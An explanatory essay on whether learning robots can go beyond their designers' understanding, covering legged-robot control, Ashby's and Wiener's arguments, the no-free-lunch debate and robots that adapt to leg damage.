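# Can learning robots go beyond what their designers understand?

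## What does it mean for a robot to be limited by its designers' understanding?

A learning robot gets its rule for choosing movements from practice, recorded examples or simulated evolution. In older robots, an engineer wrote that rule. People still choose a learning robot's motors and sensors, its goal and the procedure by which it learns. They have long disagreed about whether the designers' understanding therefore limits the robot. Some hold that a machine can do no more than its makers knew how to put into it. Others reply that a robot that gathers its own data about the world, and follows a rule nobody wrote, can go beyond what its makers understood. The word "limit" covers several separate claims here, and telling them apart requires some idea of how a robot works.

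### A four-legged robot on rough ground

ANYmal D is a four-legged robot with three motorised joints in each leg. In *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Li and Hutter (2026) at ETH Zurich trained it to run at up to 2.5 metres per second over stairs, slopes and gravel. To their knowledge, this is the fastest ANYmal D has gone on rough ground.

A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as the angle of a knee, into a number. An actuator turns a number into force or motion; ANYmal's actuators are the motors at its joints. Some sensors measure the robot's own body and others measure its surroundings. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses this division to sort the whole field. The controller, which many researchers call a policy, sits between the sensors and the actuators.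 It is the rule that takes in observations (the sensors' readings) and gives out an action.

The list of inputs on ANYmal D is quite short, at 323 numbers. It contains the body's velocity and turning rate, the direction of gravity, the velocity the operator has asked for, the angle and speed of each joint, the previous action, and 275 ground heights on a 2.4 by 1 metre grid around the robot. The action is twelve numbers, a target position for each joint. Even when the robot is climbing stairs, its controller only converts inputs into actions, over and over.

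Engineers could leave the observations out and have the robot play back a stored sequence of joint positions, which is open-loop control. This might work on a level floor, but on gravel the first stone that rolled under a foot would tip the body, and the stored sequence would not correct the tilt. Closed-loop control uses sensor information about the present state to compare what is happening with what should happen and correct the difference. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a control textbook, gives robustness to uncertainty as a key property of such feedback, and warns that feedback can also make a machine unstable or pass sensor noise into its movements. A closed-loop robot can cross gravel without its designers knowing where the stones lie, but only in the modest sense that even a thermostat acts on something its designer did not know.

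### Controllers that engineers write

The traditional way to make ANYmal walk is model-based control, in which engineers write down equations for the robot and its surroundings and compute the actions from them. In their survey of the method, Wensing, Posa and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization-Based Control for Dynamic Legged Robots*, give the equation of motion for a whole legged body:

M(q)ν̇ + C(q,ν)ν + τ_g(q) = Sᵀτ + J(q)ᵀλ

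Here q is the robot's configuration and ν its velocity. The left side contains the terms for inertia, the forces that arise from rotation, and gravity. The right side contains the motor torques τ and the contact forces λ between the feet and the ground, with the matrices S and J specifying which parts of the body they act on. The engineers add constraints, such as that a foot can push on the ground but not pull on it and that a motor has a maximum torque. They also choose a quantity to minimize, such as energy use. A computer then searches for the motion that minimizes this quantity while obeying the equation and the constraints.

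Nobody can solve the most general form of this problem fast enough to control a walking robot, so engineers simplify it. A popular simplification, the linear inverted pendulum, keeps only the robot's centre of mass and where its feet touch down, leaving out the joint angles. Designers often fix in advance the order in which the feet land. They may also split the problem, solving for the footsteps first and then for the body's motion. Wensing and colleagues call the choice of where to split it "an art more than a science".

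Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a non-simple way, so that someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still has trouble working out how the whole behaves. Engineers avoid building such systems when they can. They split a machine into parts, restrict how the parts affect one another, and model each part separately. Simon illustrates the benefit with a parable of two watchmakers who both make watches of a thousand pieces. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down, while Hora builds his from stable groups of ten. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a piece is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Simon extends the idea from assembly to analysis, arguing that people can study a system part by part when its parts interact only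 weakly.

Robots do not naturally divide into independent parts. What a leg should do depends on its weight, its motors and what the robot can sense, and a change to any of these alters what the others need to do. *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), a review of the field, describes ordinary engineering as often working against these dependencies to keep the design modular. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, observed that circuit designers do the same.

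Tedrake (2024) shows in *Underactuated Robotics*, his MIT course notes, that feedback can cancel a machine's natural dynamics if engineers know its equations exactly and its motors can produce any acceleration they ask for. This leaves the equation q̈ = u′, meaning that each joint accelerates as commanded. The derivation is no harder for a hundred joints than for two. But Honda's humanoid ASIMO, Tedrake's example of this approach, used roughly twenty times as much energy as a person to walk, allowing for size, and could not handle ground that its designers had not modelled. A legged robot also never quite meets the second condition, because no motor connects its trunk to the ground.

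The traditional approach still has advantages. Equations from physics tend to hold in situations nobody has tested, and they let engineers build in safety constraints and sometimes prove that the robot will stay within them. These proofs are only as good as the models behind them, as Wensing and colleagues point out, and surfaces like mud are hard to model.

### Controllers that nobody writes

In reinforcement learning, a computer finds the controller by trial and error. The controller is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights. At the start the weights are arbitrary and the robot falls over. The attempts take place in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and the ground would move, because practice on the real machine is slow and breaks things. At each moment, a formula assigns a reward, a number that measures how well the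 robot is doing. The learning algorithm shifts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, and the next round of attempts begins. Ha and colleagues report that a modern simulator can supply nearly a million moments of experience per second.

Engineers specify what they want the robot to do through the reward. Li and colleagues used a reward with nine terms. The main term is exp(−‖error‖²/0.25), where the error is the difference between the robot's horizontal velocity and the commanded velocity. It equals 1 for a perfect match, about 0.37 for an error of half a metre per second and about 0.02 for one of a full metre per second. Other terms penalize bouncing, abrupt commands, high torque and collisions, and one favours steps that keep a foot in the air for more than half a second. No term specifies where the robot should put a foot on a staircase. Engineers choose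 the terms and tune their weights by hand, and Ha and colleagues know of no general rules for doing so.

Li and colleagues also let their program decide the order of training. They had 600 training tasks, combining five terrains, four levels of difficulty and thirty ranges of speed and turning rate, and saw no clear way to tell whether slow walking on stairs is harder than fast running on gravel. The program measured how much the average reward on each task had risen since the last check and gave the robot more practice on the tasks where it had risen most.

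A simulator is a set of equations that people wrote, so Ha and colleagues advise caution about the term "model-free", which is common for this kind of learning. The equations are also approximate. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists what simulators tend to leave out: legs that bend under load, a battery whose voltage sags, joints that wear, and friction that changes from one patch of ground to the next. Because of this difference between simulation and reality, called the reality gap, a controller may do worse on the physical robot than it did in simulation. In the worst case, a controller scores well by exploiting an error in the simulator, and the same behaviour then fails on the real machine. The problem was milder on ANYmal D, where the map of ground heights became noisy at speed. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second network, with a memory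 of past readings, to reproduce the behaviour of the first.

That last step was imitation learning, which needs no reward. Someone records an expert's observations and actions, and an algorithm trains a network to give nearly the same action as the expert for each observation. The expert may be a person who steers the robot or, as here, another controller. Plain copying often fails even when the network fits the recordings well, because a small error puts the robot in a position slightly unlike any in the recordings, where its next action is a little worse, and the errors compound until the robot falls. A common remedy is to let the trained network control the robot, record what the expert would have done in the positions the robot reached, and add those actions to the training data.

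An evolutionary algorithm requires even less from its designers. In the procedure Floreano and Keller describe in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010), each candidate robot has a genome, a string of characters that sets the strengths of the connections in its neural network. The first genomes are random. Every candidate attempts the task and receives a score from a fitness function, which for ANYmal might be the distance it covers before it falls. The program keeps the genomes with the best scores, recombines them in pairs, makes random changes and tests the results on the task, repeating this for as many generations as needed. The fitness function plays the same role as the reward in reinforcement learning, though it commonly scores a whole attempt at once. The same procedure can vary the shape of the body along with the controller.

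### Four limits and their tests

The claim that the designers' understanding limits ANYmal could be about how well the robot walks, what facts it uses, what it can detect, or whether anyone can explain it.

The performance limit is the claim that a robot cannot do a task better than its designers could have programmed it to. Testing it requires comparing the learned controller with the best one that engineers have written and understand, on the same robot and the same ground. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison on two older generations of the ANYmal robot. In mud, the learned controller averaged 0.34 metres per second and the model-based one 0.20. Carrying a 10-kilogram load, the robot climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres under the learned controller and none under the model-based one. The learned controller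 did better than that opponent, but the claim is about what designers could have programmed, and a better hand-written controller may appear next year. Any verdict on performance therefore has to name the controller used for comparison and the date.

The knowledge limit is the claim that a robot cannot use facts about the world that its designers did not know. The interesting cases involve general facts, such as how a material behaves or which way of moving works. If particular facts counted, such as the position of one stone, every closed-loop robot would be a counterexample. A robot would go beyond the limit if its success demonstrably depended on a general fact that its designers had neither known nor put into the program, the reward, the simulator or the examples. Showing that dependence would require the robot to fail when the fact no longer held.

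By that test, the older ANYmals do less well than their walking suggests. When a step caught a foot in mid-swing, the robot lifted the foot higher and cleared the step. Lee and colleagues stress that they did not specify this reflex during training, but engineers had been writing foot-lifting reflexes into conventional controllers for years, so the training reproduced something its designers already knew. The robot's performance on mud is harder to judge. Lee and colleagues simulated only rigid ground, and the robot still coped with mud and snow. That success doesn't show whether the robot relied on some fact about mud in particular or just walked in a way that tolerates all sorts of disturbance.

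The sensing limit is the claim that a robot cannot register kinds of things its designers gave it no means to detect. To test this, one changes something that nobody provided a detector for, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the robot's behavior reliably changes. The controller that Lee and colleagues built responded to slips even though it had no camera input or foot sensors, only joint readings and a device that measures the body's motion. This isn't a counterexample, because slips show up in the joint readings over time, and the researchers gave the network a long history of those readings so that it could detect such events. Painting a staircase red, by contrast, would change none of ANYmal D's 323 input numbers. A counterexample would be a robot that walked differently on warm days because some part of it responded to heat in a way no one had planned, and the robot had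 learned to use that response.

The last limit is the explanation limit, the claim that designers can always explain how their robot does what it does. "Explain" has to mean more than describing how they trained a learned controller and printing out every weight, since its designers can always do that. A fair test is whether they can predict, without running the robot or a simulation of it, what it will do in a situation they have not yet tried, or what will go wrong if they alter a given part of the network. If they honestly try and cannot, the robot has exceeded this limit. Lee and colleagues carefully measured their robot's reflex and found that the front feet rise about 13 centimetres in normal walking on flat ground and as much as 22.5 after a foot gets trapped. These measurements describe the robot's behaviour but don't explain how the network distinguishes a trapped foot from a free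 one.

How capable a robot is and how well its designers understand it can vary separately. Ha and colleagues describe early walking robots whose engineers wrote the gait themselves and used reinforcement learning to tune only a few numbers. A robot built this way can walk better than one tuned by hand, and its designers still understand every term in its controller. Conversely, if Li and colleagues had stopped training after the first few minutes, their network would have been about as hard to interpret as the finished one, but the robot would have fallen down the stairs.

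## Can trial and selection find what a designer could not supply?

The best-known argument that a machine cannot exceed its makers comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that nobody finished building and that would have taken its instructions from punched cards. "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform," she wrote, and she denied that it could originate anything. Her remark is hard to fault as a description of that engine, which would have had no sensors and no way of changing its own instructions. The dispute since then has been over machines that have sensors and can change their own instructions.

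Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). If she meant that machines never surprise us, he thought she was wrong, because they often surprised him. People who think otherwise, he argued, assume that anyone who knows a set of facts also knows everything that follows from them. A person can know every rule of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. Still, a machine can surprise its designer without surpassing them, since the designer may just have been careless.

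Turing's other reply was that a machine might learn. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it with rewards and punishments. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes in the structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, which amounts to denying the explanation limit in advance. But Turing had no such machine to show, and he left it unclear how a machine selected by the experimenter's judgement could end up with better judgement than the experimenter.

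### Ashby's chess player

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, took up that puzzle in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* (1952). Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already granted that a chess program might defeat its designer, but a machine can do that just by calculating further ahead. Ashby used "outplay" in a stricter sense. If the designer can see only three moves ahead, so can the machine, and it has to win by judging positions better than he does.

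A designer who is a mediocre player might try to supply that judgement himself, by writing rules such as never giving up the queen for a lesser piece. Because the rules express what he knows, they will forbid some moves that a master would play, and the machine will never play those moves however long it practises. Ashby's remedy was to let a random source, such as a Geiger counter, propose the ways of playing. A Geiger counter contains no knowledge of chess, so most of its proposals are rubbish, but it doesn't exclude the master's moves, and they turn up now and then. The machine then plays games, keeps what led to wins and drops what led to losses. Its designer has to know the rules of chess and be able to recognize checkmate, but he needs no strategy. This solves Turing's puzzle, because judging who won a game takes far less skill than winning it.

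Ashby presented the idea in March 1952 at the ninth Macy conference, a meeting of cybernetics researchers in New York. Two engineers there, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that a random source adds no information about chess, and that a machine working through the possibilities in a fixed order would do as well if the only aim is to leave no good move out. Both objections are correct, but they barely weaken his argument. The information about chess comes from the wins and losses, and the argument works with any source of moves that includes the good ones. Turing had noticed that randomness does have a practical use, because a systematic search may have to get through a long block of bad candidates before it reaches a good one.

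Bigelow then restated the question as a race between the machine and its designer. Both can play games and keep count of what works, so whichever gathers statistics faster will become the better player. On this account, the designer could in principle learn whatever the machine learned, but he doesn't have the time. The performance limit therefore depends on how much time designers have, and a mediocre player with ten thousand years of practice games might write excellent rules.

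In the introduction to the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* in Ashby's collected papers, the editor concludes from the essay that the true designer of a learning machine is its builder together with the environment that sends it information. According to the notes in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, Ashby argued in 1962 that no machine really organizes itself. If the rule that governs a machine's behaviour changes in response to some input, then the machine and the source of that input together follow a single rule that never changed. Ashby therefore agreed with Lovelace that a machine does not produce something from nothing, but disagreed that everything in it has to come from the designer.

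### Selection in two stages

Ashby extended the argument from chess to problems in general in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), which *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* reprints. He held that solving a problem means selecting an answer from a set of possibilities, and that producing the possibilities is the easy part. He coded a short trigonometric equation as 73 binary symbols and calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, bouncing left or right, produce this sequence more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also produce every false equation of the same length. On this view, we admire a genius for being able to reject most ideas.

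Ashby then took up the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He wrote that medieval engineers must often have said something similar about power, since no lever or pulley gives out more work than a person puts in. Yet a stoker can keep a whole factory running without breaking the law of conservation of energy, because shovelling coal into the furnace takes much less energy than the coal releases when it burns. Ashby thought selection could work in two stages in the same way. Someone who hesitates between two plumbers, Brown and Green, and chooses Green has made a selection of one bit, a choice between two equal possibilities. The secretary who then looks up Green's number picks it out of a directory of 50,000, which is a selection of about 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000).

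The example is fair, but the secretary can make a 15.6-bit selection only because somebody compiled the directory. The extra selection needs a source, just as the stoker's extra power comes from the coal. For a learning robot, the obvious candidate is the world in which it tries things out.

Ashby had built a machine that worked this way, the homeostat. It consisted of four boxes of electrical components that disturbed one another, each box with a needle. If the needles strayed from the centre, the machine switched to new connection settings from a table of random numbers until all four needles were stable at the centre, and then it kept those settings. The table offered about 300,000 combinations. Ashby hadn't worked out which of them would be stable for any given arrangement of the boxes, and a bystander could rearrange the boxes at will.

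Ashby also proved that if a machine of this type settles, it does so in a state that satisfies the designer's condition. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will settle. Elsewhere he claimed that every isolated deterministic system moves towards equilibrium. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* calls this an overstatement, since some chaotic systems wander over nearly all their possible states.

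Even a machine that is sure to settle may take too long, and Ashby thought this the most serious objection to his proposal. If a problem has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values, a machine that has to test every combination faces 100¹⁰⁰⁰ tests. At one test per second, this would take more than 10¹⁹⁹² years. At a million tests per microsecond, it would still take about 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years. But if the machine can find the right value for each component separately, it needs only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day at one per second. Real problems fall somewhere between these extremes. Ashby expected many social and economic problems to lie near the easy one. A walking robot is harder because its parts are tightly connected.

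### Wiener against Samuel

By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a checkers program that improved with practice. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, used machines of this kind as his main evidence that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

In Wiener's account, a simple game-playing machine gives each possible move a score, a weighted combination of factors such as the value of the pieces gained and how freely they can move. A learning machine also reviews its past games and works out which weights would have best fitted the won games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could play markedly better than the person who had programmed it. But it used the same strategy at every stage, so it was clumsy at finishing off an opponent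 when few pieces were left. Practice could change the weights, but it could not add a factor missing from the list or divide the game into stages.

Wiener was more cautious about whether people can understand such machines. He allowed that, in principle, we may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine we can build. But he worried that if a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may understand what it did only when it is too late to intervene. On this view, the explanation limit could hold for someone with unlimited time but fail for an engineer who has to respond while the robot is running.

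Samuel disagreed with him in print that September. Malfunctions aside, he wrote, "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified. This put him on Lovelace's side, but his point was that the machine had no will of its own, and he didn't deny that a program like his checkers player could beat the person who wrote it.

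Whether his sentence sets a limit on machines depends on what "put in" covers. Samuel put in the list of factors and the procedure for adjusting their weights, but not the final weights, which he could not have written down beforehand. If those weights count as "put in" because they followed from his procedure and the games played, then so does every possible result of every possible program, and the sentence no longer rules out anything a machine might do. The rules of checkers determine which weights play well. Samuel knew those rules completely and still couldn't see what followed from them, as Turing would have expected.

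### Counting the information in a search

Fifty years later, William Dembski and Robert Marks tried to measure how much someone has to put into a search. Both are known as proponents of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of a designer, and their measure is part of a long argument about biological evolution. But *Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) is about computer searches in general, and evolutionary algorithms are among its main targets.

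They begin with a blind search, one that picks candidates with no guidance, and call its probability of success p. They call the success probability of the search under study q. The active information is then

I₊ = log₂(q/p)

It is zero if the search does no better than blind guessing. If the search always succeeds, it equals −log₂ p, the full difficulty of the problem. It is negative if the guidance is misleading.

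Their example is a combination lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9, and eight tries to open it. There are 100,000 combinations, so p = 8/100,000 = 0.00008. If someone reveals that every digit is even, only 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations remain, and q = 8/3,125 = 0.00256. The active information is log₂ 32, or 5 bits, one for each wheel, because the hint halves the possibilities on every wheel.

A small change to the lock makes the example more like a learning robot. Suppose that nobody gives a hint, but each wheel clicks when it shows the right digit. A simple program sets every wheel to 0, then leaves alone any wheel that clicks and moves the others on by one. It opens the lock within eight tries if all five digits lie between 0 and 7, which has a probability of 0.8⁵ = 0.32768. The active information is log₂(0.32768/0.00008) = log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. The programmer knew that the wheels click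 but didn't know any of the digits.

Dembski and Marks would still credit the programmer, because they hold that the information in a search comes from the programmer's decisions about how to build knowledge of the problem into the algorithm. One example they give of such knowledge is listening to a lock's tumblers. They also count it as external knowledge when an evolutionary algorithm learns which of two offspring is fitter, and compare this to the children's game in which someone calls out "warmer" or "colder". They conclude that it is inappropriate to describe evolutionary algorithms as creators of novel information.

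Ashby could have accepted most of this. The clicks come from outside the program, and without them it would be guessing blindly. But a programmer can know that a lock clicks without knowing its combination, and a single figure of 12 bits doesn't separate what the programmer knew from what the lock supplied. The measure can also be positive when nobody knew anything useful. Dembski and Marks show that Q blind guesses have about log₂ Q bits of active information when compared with a single guess, so 1,024 blind guesses have 10 bits, which reflect only the number of guesses.

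### No free lunch

Dembski and Marks base their argument on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem covers any search that tries candidates one at a time without repeating any, and that may use earlier results to choose what to try next. If we average over every possible way of scoring the candidates, all such searches do equally well.

To see why, imagine a robot with three gaits, each of which either works or makes it fall. There are then 2³ = 8 possible worlds. A search that can try two gaits fails only in the two worlds where both make the robot fall, so it succeeds in six of the eight, whichever two it tries. Using the first result to choose the second gait makes no difference, because that result gives no information about the other gaits. Among the four worlds in which the first gait fails, each remaining gait works in exactly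 two.

In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, Häggström (2005) turns this into a short general proof. Giving every assignment of scores the same probability is equivalent to drawing each candidate's score independently at random, so the scores a search has already seen give no information about the next one. Häggström, a mathematical statistician, considers the theorem correct and close to trivial. He compares it to the fact that when a well-shuffled pack of cards lies face down on a table, no method of turning them over finds the ace of spades faster than any other.

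A uniform average over all possible fitness landscapes, the maps from each genome to how well its owner does, is a poor model of real ones. If each genome's fitness were set independently at random, altering one letter of an animal's DNA would do as much harm as replacing all of it with random letters. Häggström notes that, given the human mutation rate, we would all be dead. In real landscapes, similar genomes tend to have similar fitness. This clustering, as he calls it, lets a search gain by staying close to its best result so far. A uniform average gives clustered landscapes almost no weight. In *How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?*, Häggström compares this to choosing the colour of each pixel in a picture at random, which practically always produces plain grey.

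Ashby wrote in 1956 that if a function is discontinuous and arbitrary, the only way to find its maximum is to try every combination. He added that continuity is common in nature, and that where it holds, a search can often move directly toward the maximum. He thought chess was a misleading test of machines because moving a rook one square can change everything. Robots face both gradual and abrupt changes. Bending a knee slightly more usually changes a stride only slightly, but the change can be large if the foot catches on a step.

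Häggström was attacking a book that Dembski published in 2002, before the work on active information. Wolpert, who co-discovered the theorem, attacked the same book in *Wolpert's review of NFL* (2002). He called its argument "written in jello" because Dembski never specified the quantities that the theorem requires. He also objected that species evolve together, each changing the landscape that the others face, and cited recent results suggesting that the theorem fails then. Häggström rejected this second objection. He thought one could easily devise a version of the theorem for species that evolve together, and just as easily see that it would be irrelevant to real biology. The disagreement matters for Ashby's chess player if it practises against a copy that is also learning, since its opponent then changes as it does. But Häggström's main reply applies whether or not the opponent learns,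 because it concerns the average and not the number of players.

Wolpert conceded that biology would have had a major mystery to explain if Dembski had shown that some natural search process outperformed all but a fraction 10⁻⁵⁰ of the alternatives. The success of a search does need explaining. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) asked where the assistance in a successful search comes from, and argued that finding a good search itself requires a search. The mathematical core of a later version of this argument, written with Winston Ewert, is that at most a fraction p/q of randomly drawn searches will succeed with probability q or better. For the clicking lock, that is at most one search in 4,096.

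*Fitness surfaces and searches* (Felsenstein and English, 2015) examines which searches this count includes. Most of them ignore fitness, and some seek out the worst candidates, so any process that favours fitter candidates already belongs to a tiny minority. The paper gives the example of a creature with a DNA sequence of 1,000 letters that looks at all 3,000 sequences one letter away and moves to the fittest if it is better than its own. After one such move, the creature is about 3,001 times as likely to have found the single best sequence as it would be with one random guess. Even when every fitness is an independent random number, the creature typically stops at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all sequences.

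Those two results are weaker than they look. The climber examines 3,001 sequences to make its first move, and 3,001 blind guesses would raise the odds by the same factor. Similarly, the best of about 5,000 blind guesses would typically beat 99.98% of all sequences. Climbing therefore has no advantage over guessing here, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. It does have an advantage when the landscape is smooth. In the most favourable case, 49 moves raise the chance of finding the best sequence by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁷, although the climber examines only about 147,000 sequences. Felsenstein and English trace smoothness to ordinary physics, in which distant things interact only weakly, so most changes to an organism do not affect everything else about it, and the search can work without anyone specially choosing a landscape.

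### Where the information comes from

The two sides agree about more than their tone suggests. In *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), Felsenstein and English say they dispute what follows from the theorems, not the theorems themselves. Felsenstein had already argued in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) that, on Dembski and Marks's own picture, natural selection transfers information from the fitness landscape into the genome. His example was Richard Dawkins's "Weasel" program, which finds a 28-letter phrase by keeping the best of many random variations. It needs about 728 tries, while blind typing would need about 10⁴⁰, a difference of about 124 bits. ID the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026) reports Dembski's current view that a search redistributes information from sources that already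 existed.

In Weasel, the information came from Dawkins, who typed the target phrase into the program. The information has a different source when a robot learns to walk on real ground. Its engineers choose the score, but gravity, friction and the stiffness of its legs determine which gaits earn a high one. Dembski may answer that somebody must have designed the laws of physics too. Felsenstein and English would leave that question to cosmologists, and it doesn't affect the knowledge limit, which concerns the robot's designers, because they did not supply the information that came from the ground.

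Most learning robots, however, do their trials in simulation. The search can still find a gait that nobody had thought of. That gait follows from equations the designers knew but could not work through, which raises Samuel's question again of whether they "put in" the result. But the search cannot find a fact that the equations leave out, as those for the older ANYmals left out mud. Trials on a physical machine are not limited in this way. When Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip, the result depended on properties of the silicon that he had not modelled.

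## How much can sensing add to what the designers knew?

A robot that practises on real ground can pick up facts that its designers left out of the simulator, but only through its sensors. What a sensor reading adds depends on what the controller does with it. A thermostat, a robot that works out the weight of its load, and a robot that learns to limp all use feedback, but their designers need to know very different amounts beforehand.

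### Three ways to use a reading

The simplest controllers follow a fixed rule. A thermostat's designer decides that the heating comes on below 19 degrees, and no reading changes that rule. The thermostat responds only to a particular fact, the temperature of one room, so it does not pass the knowledge limit.

Other controllers estimate unknown numbers in equations that people wrote. Suppose a robot has to push crates of unknown weight across a smooth floor. Its engineers program in Newton's law, force = mass × acceleration, and leave the mass blank. If a push of 20 newtons accelerates a crate at 0.5 metres per second squared, the controller calculates a mass of 40 kilograms and plans the next push accordingly. The same method can estimate how slippery an unfamiliar flooring material is, a general fact that the designers may not have known. Estimation can therefore go beyond what the designers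 knew, but only by filling in values they left blank. If a crate is half full of water, the sloshing makes the estimated mass fluctuate, and the controller cannot infer that there is water inside.

Engineers use this approach to help legged robots recover from damage. In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025), the robot identifies its changed body by fitting its motion readings to written equations. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) also uses a written model of the robot's dynamics, but with an evolutionary algorithm that searches for a new gait. The method restored walking in a six-legged robot missing one or two legs, but the paper leaves partial damage to a leg for future work. Methods like these can handle only damage that the equations can represent.

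A robot can also learn a model of its own motion without anyone writing the model's equations. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) gave a legged robot with 12 motors one forward-facing camera. A neural network takes in five consecutive images and a proposed command for each motor, and predicts how the robot's position and orientation will change. About five times a second, the robot uses the network to test 100 candidate sets of commands and carries out the set with the best predicted result. The network contains no equation for friction or sensing delays, so it has to learn their effects from examples.

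At first, those examples came from a simulator, and the researchers weighed the robot's components and entered the masses to make it realistic. The network could hardly learn anything about the robot that the simulator lacked. After damage, however, the robot retrained on images it collected in the real world, and these could contain facts that no one had supplied. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, used no simulator. Their soft robotic wrist adapted in real time to cuts, burns and repairs while it traced a path. This is a better candidate for passing the knowledge limit, because the designers had no simulator in which to model the effect of a burn.

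Avtges and colleagues distinguish robots that learn a model of their changed body, as these two do, from robots that search for a working controller without modelling the body first. The best-known experiment on damage used a robot of the second kind.

### Walking on a broken leg

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) objected that existing robots "can diagnose only anticipated failure modes" and need a prepared plan for each one. Their six-legged robot makes no diagnosis. When Nature published the work in 2015, Scientific American wrote in *Resilient Robot Recovers Instinctively* that engineers will always face problems they have not foreseen or cannot diagnose from a distance.

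Most of the computation took place before anything broke. Each gait had 36 adjustable numbers, such as how far a joint swings and when. A program simulated millions of gaits on an intact robot and sorted them by the share of time each of the six legs spent on the ground. Five levels for each leg gave 5⁶ = 15,625 types of gait. The program kept the fastest gait it found of each type, which produced a map of about 13,000 gaits and their predicted speeds.

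When the real robot detects that it has slowed down, it picks a promising gait from the map, tries it for a few seconds and measures its speed with a depth camera. It then corrects the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser degree, for similar ones, so one bad trial can lower the predictions for a whole family of gaits. It stops once it has tried a gait whose speed is more than 90% of the highest speed the map still predicts. In the four damage conditions, this typically took eight trials and about a minute.

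Cully and colleagues compared the results with a classic hand-designed gait that moves the legs in two groups of three:

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found by the robot (median, m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

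The rows for damage are weak evidence about the performance limit, because nobody had designed the classic gait for a robot with a broken leg. A fairer test would compare the robot with an engineer who could look at the damage and write a new gait for it. The first row is also a fairer comparison, and the robot was about 30% faster in that one.

As for the knowledge limit, the robot picked its limp out of a map made before the accident, much as Ashby's secretary picked a number out of a directory that somebody had compiled. Choosing one gait from 13,000 supplies at most 13.7 bits of selection. The eight trials added the fact that this gait works on this broken body. In one run with the middle left leg missing, the gaits that still did well were those that used that leg least, so the robot's success did depend on the damage. Anyone looking at the robot could have guessed that much, but nobody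 had told the robot, and it had no detector for missing legs. The designers also had not supplied the more general fact of which five-legged gaits are fast, though they could have found it out by testing the gaits themselves, which is Bigelow's point about gathering statistics.

The designers supplied the simulator, the score and the six quantities that organize the map. Their choice of quantities mattered little, since the results were similar when Cully and colleagues drew six at random from a list of 63. But the map was essential, because a standard search over the 36 numbers without it found no working gait.

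Later work has removed some of these inputs. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) replaced the simulated gaits with skills that a robot had learned in the real world, then used the 2015 method to choose among them after damage. This worked well for damaged upper-leg joints, but when a whole leg failed, a rival method that kept its skills closer to the best one did better. A gait may also do well in a short trial but get worse with continued use. To address this, Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, ran the candidate gaits repeatedly beforehand to learn how their performance changes, which improved the final gait in all three classes of damage.

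*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), a more radical successor, has no map and uses a single network trained on about 100,000 simulated robots with randomly generated bodies. The network can use up to about 18 seconds of past observations and actions, whereas earlier walking controllers used a few hundred milliseconds. In simulation, it scored 0.96 out of 1 on ten commercial and research robots it had not been trained on, compared with 0.99 for networks trained on each robot separately.

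The researchers then changed the bodies of real robots. When they locked a knee on a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs within two or three seconds. When they cut off the lower legs, the robot stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began swinging its thighs widely and moved off. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third.

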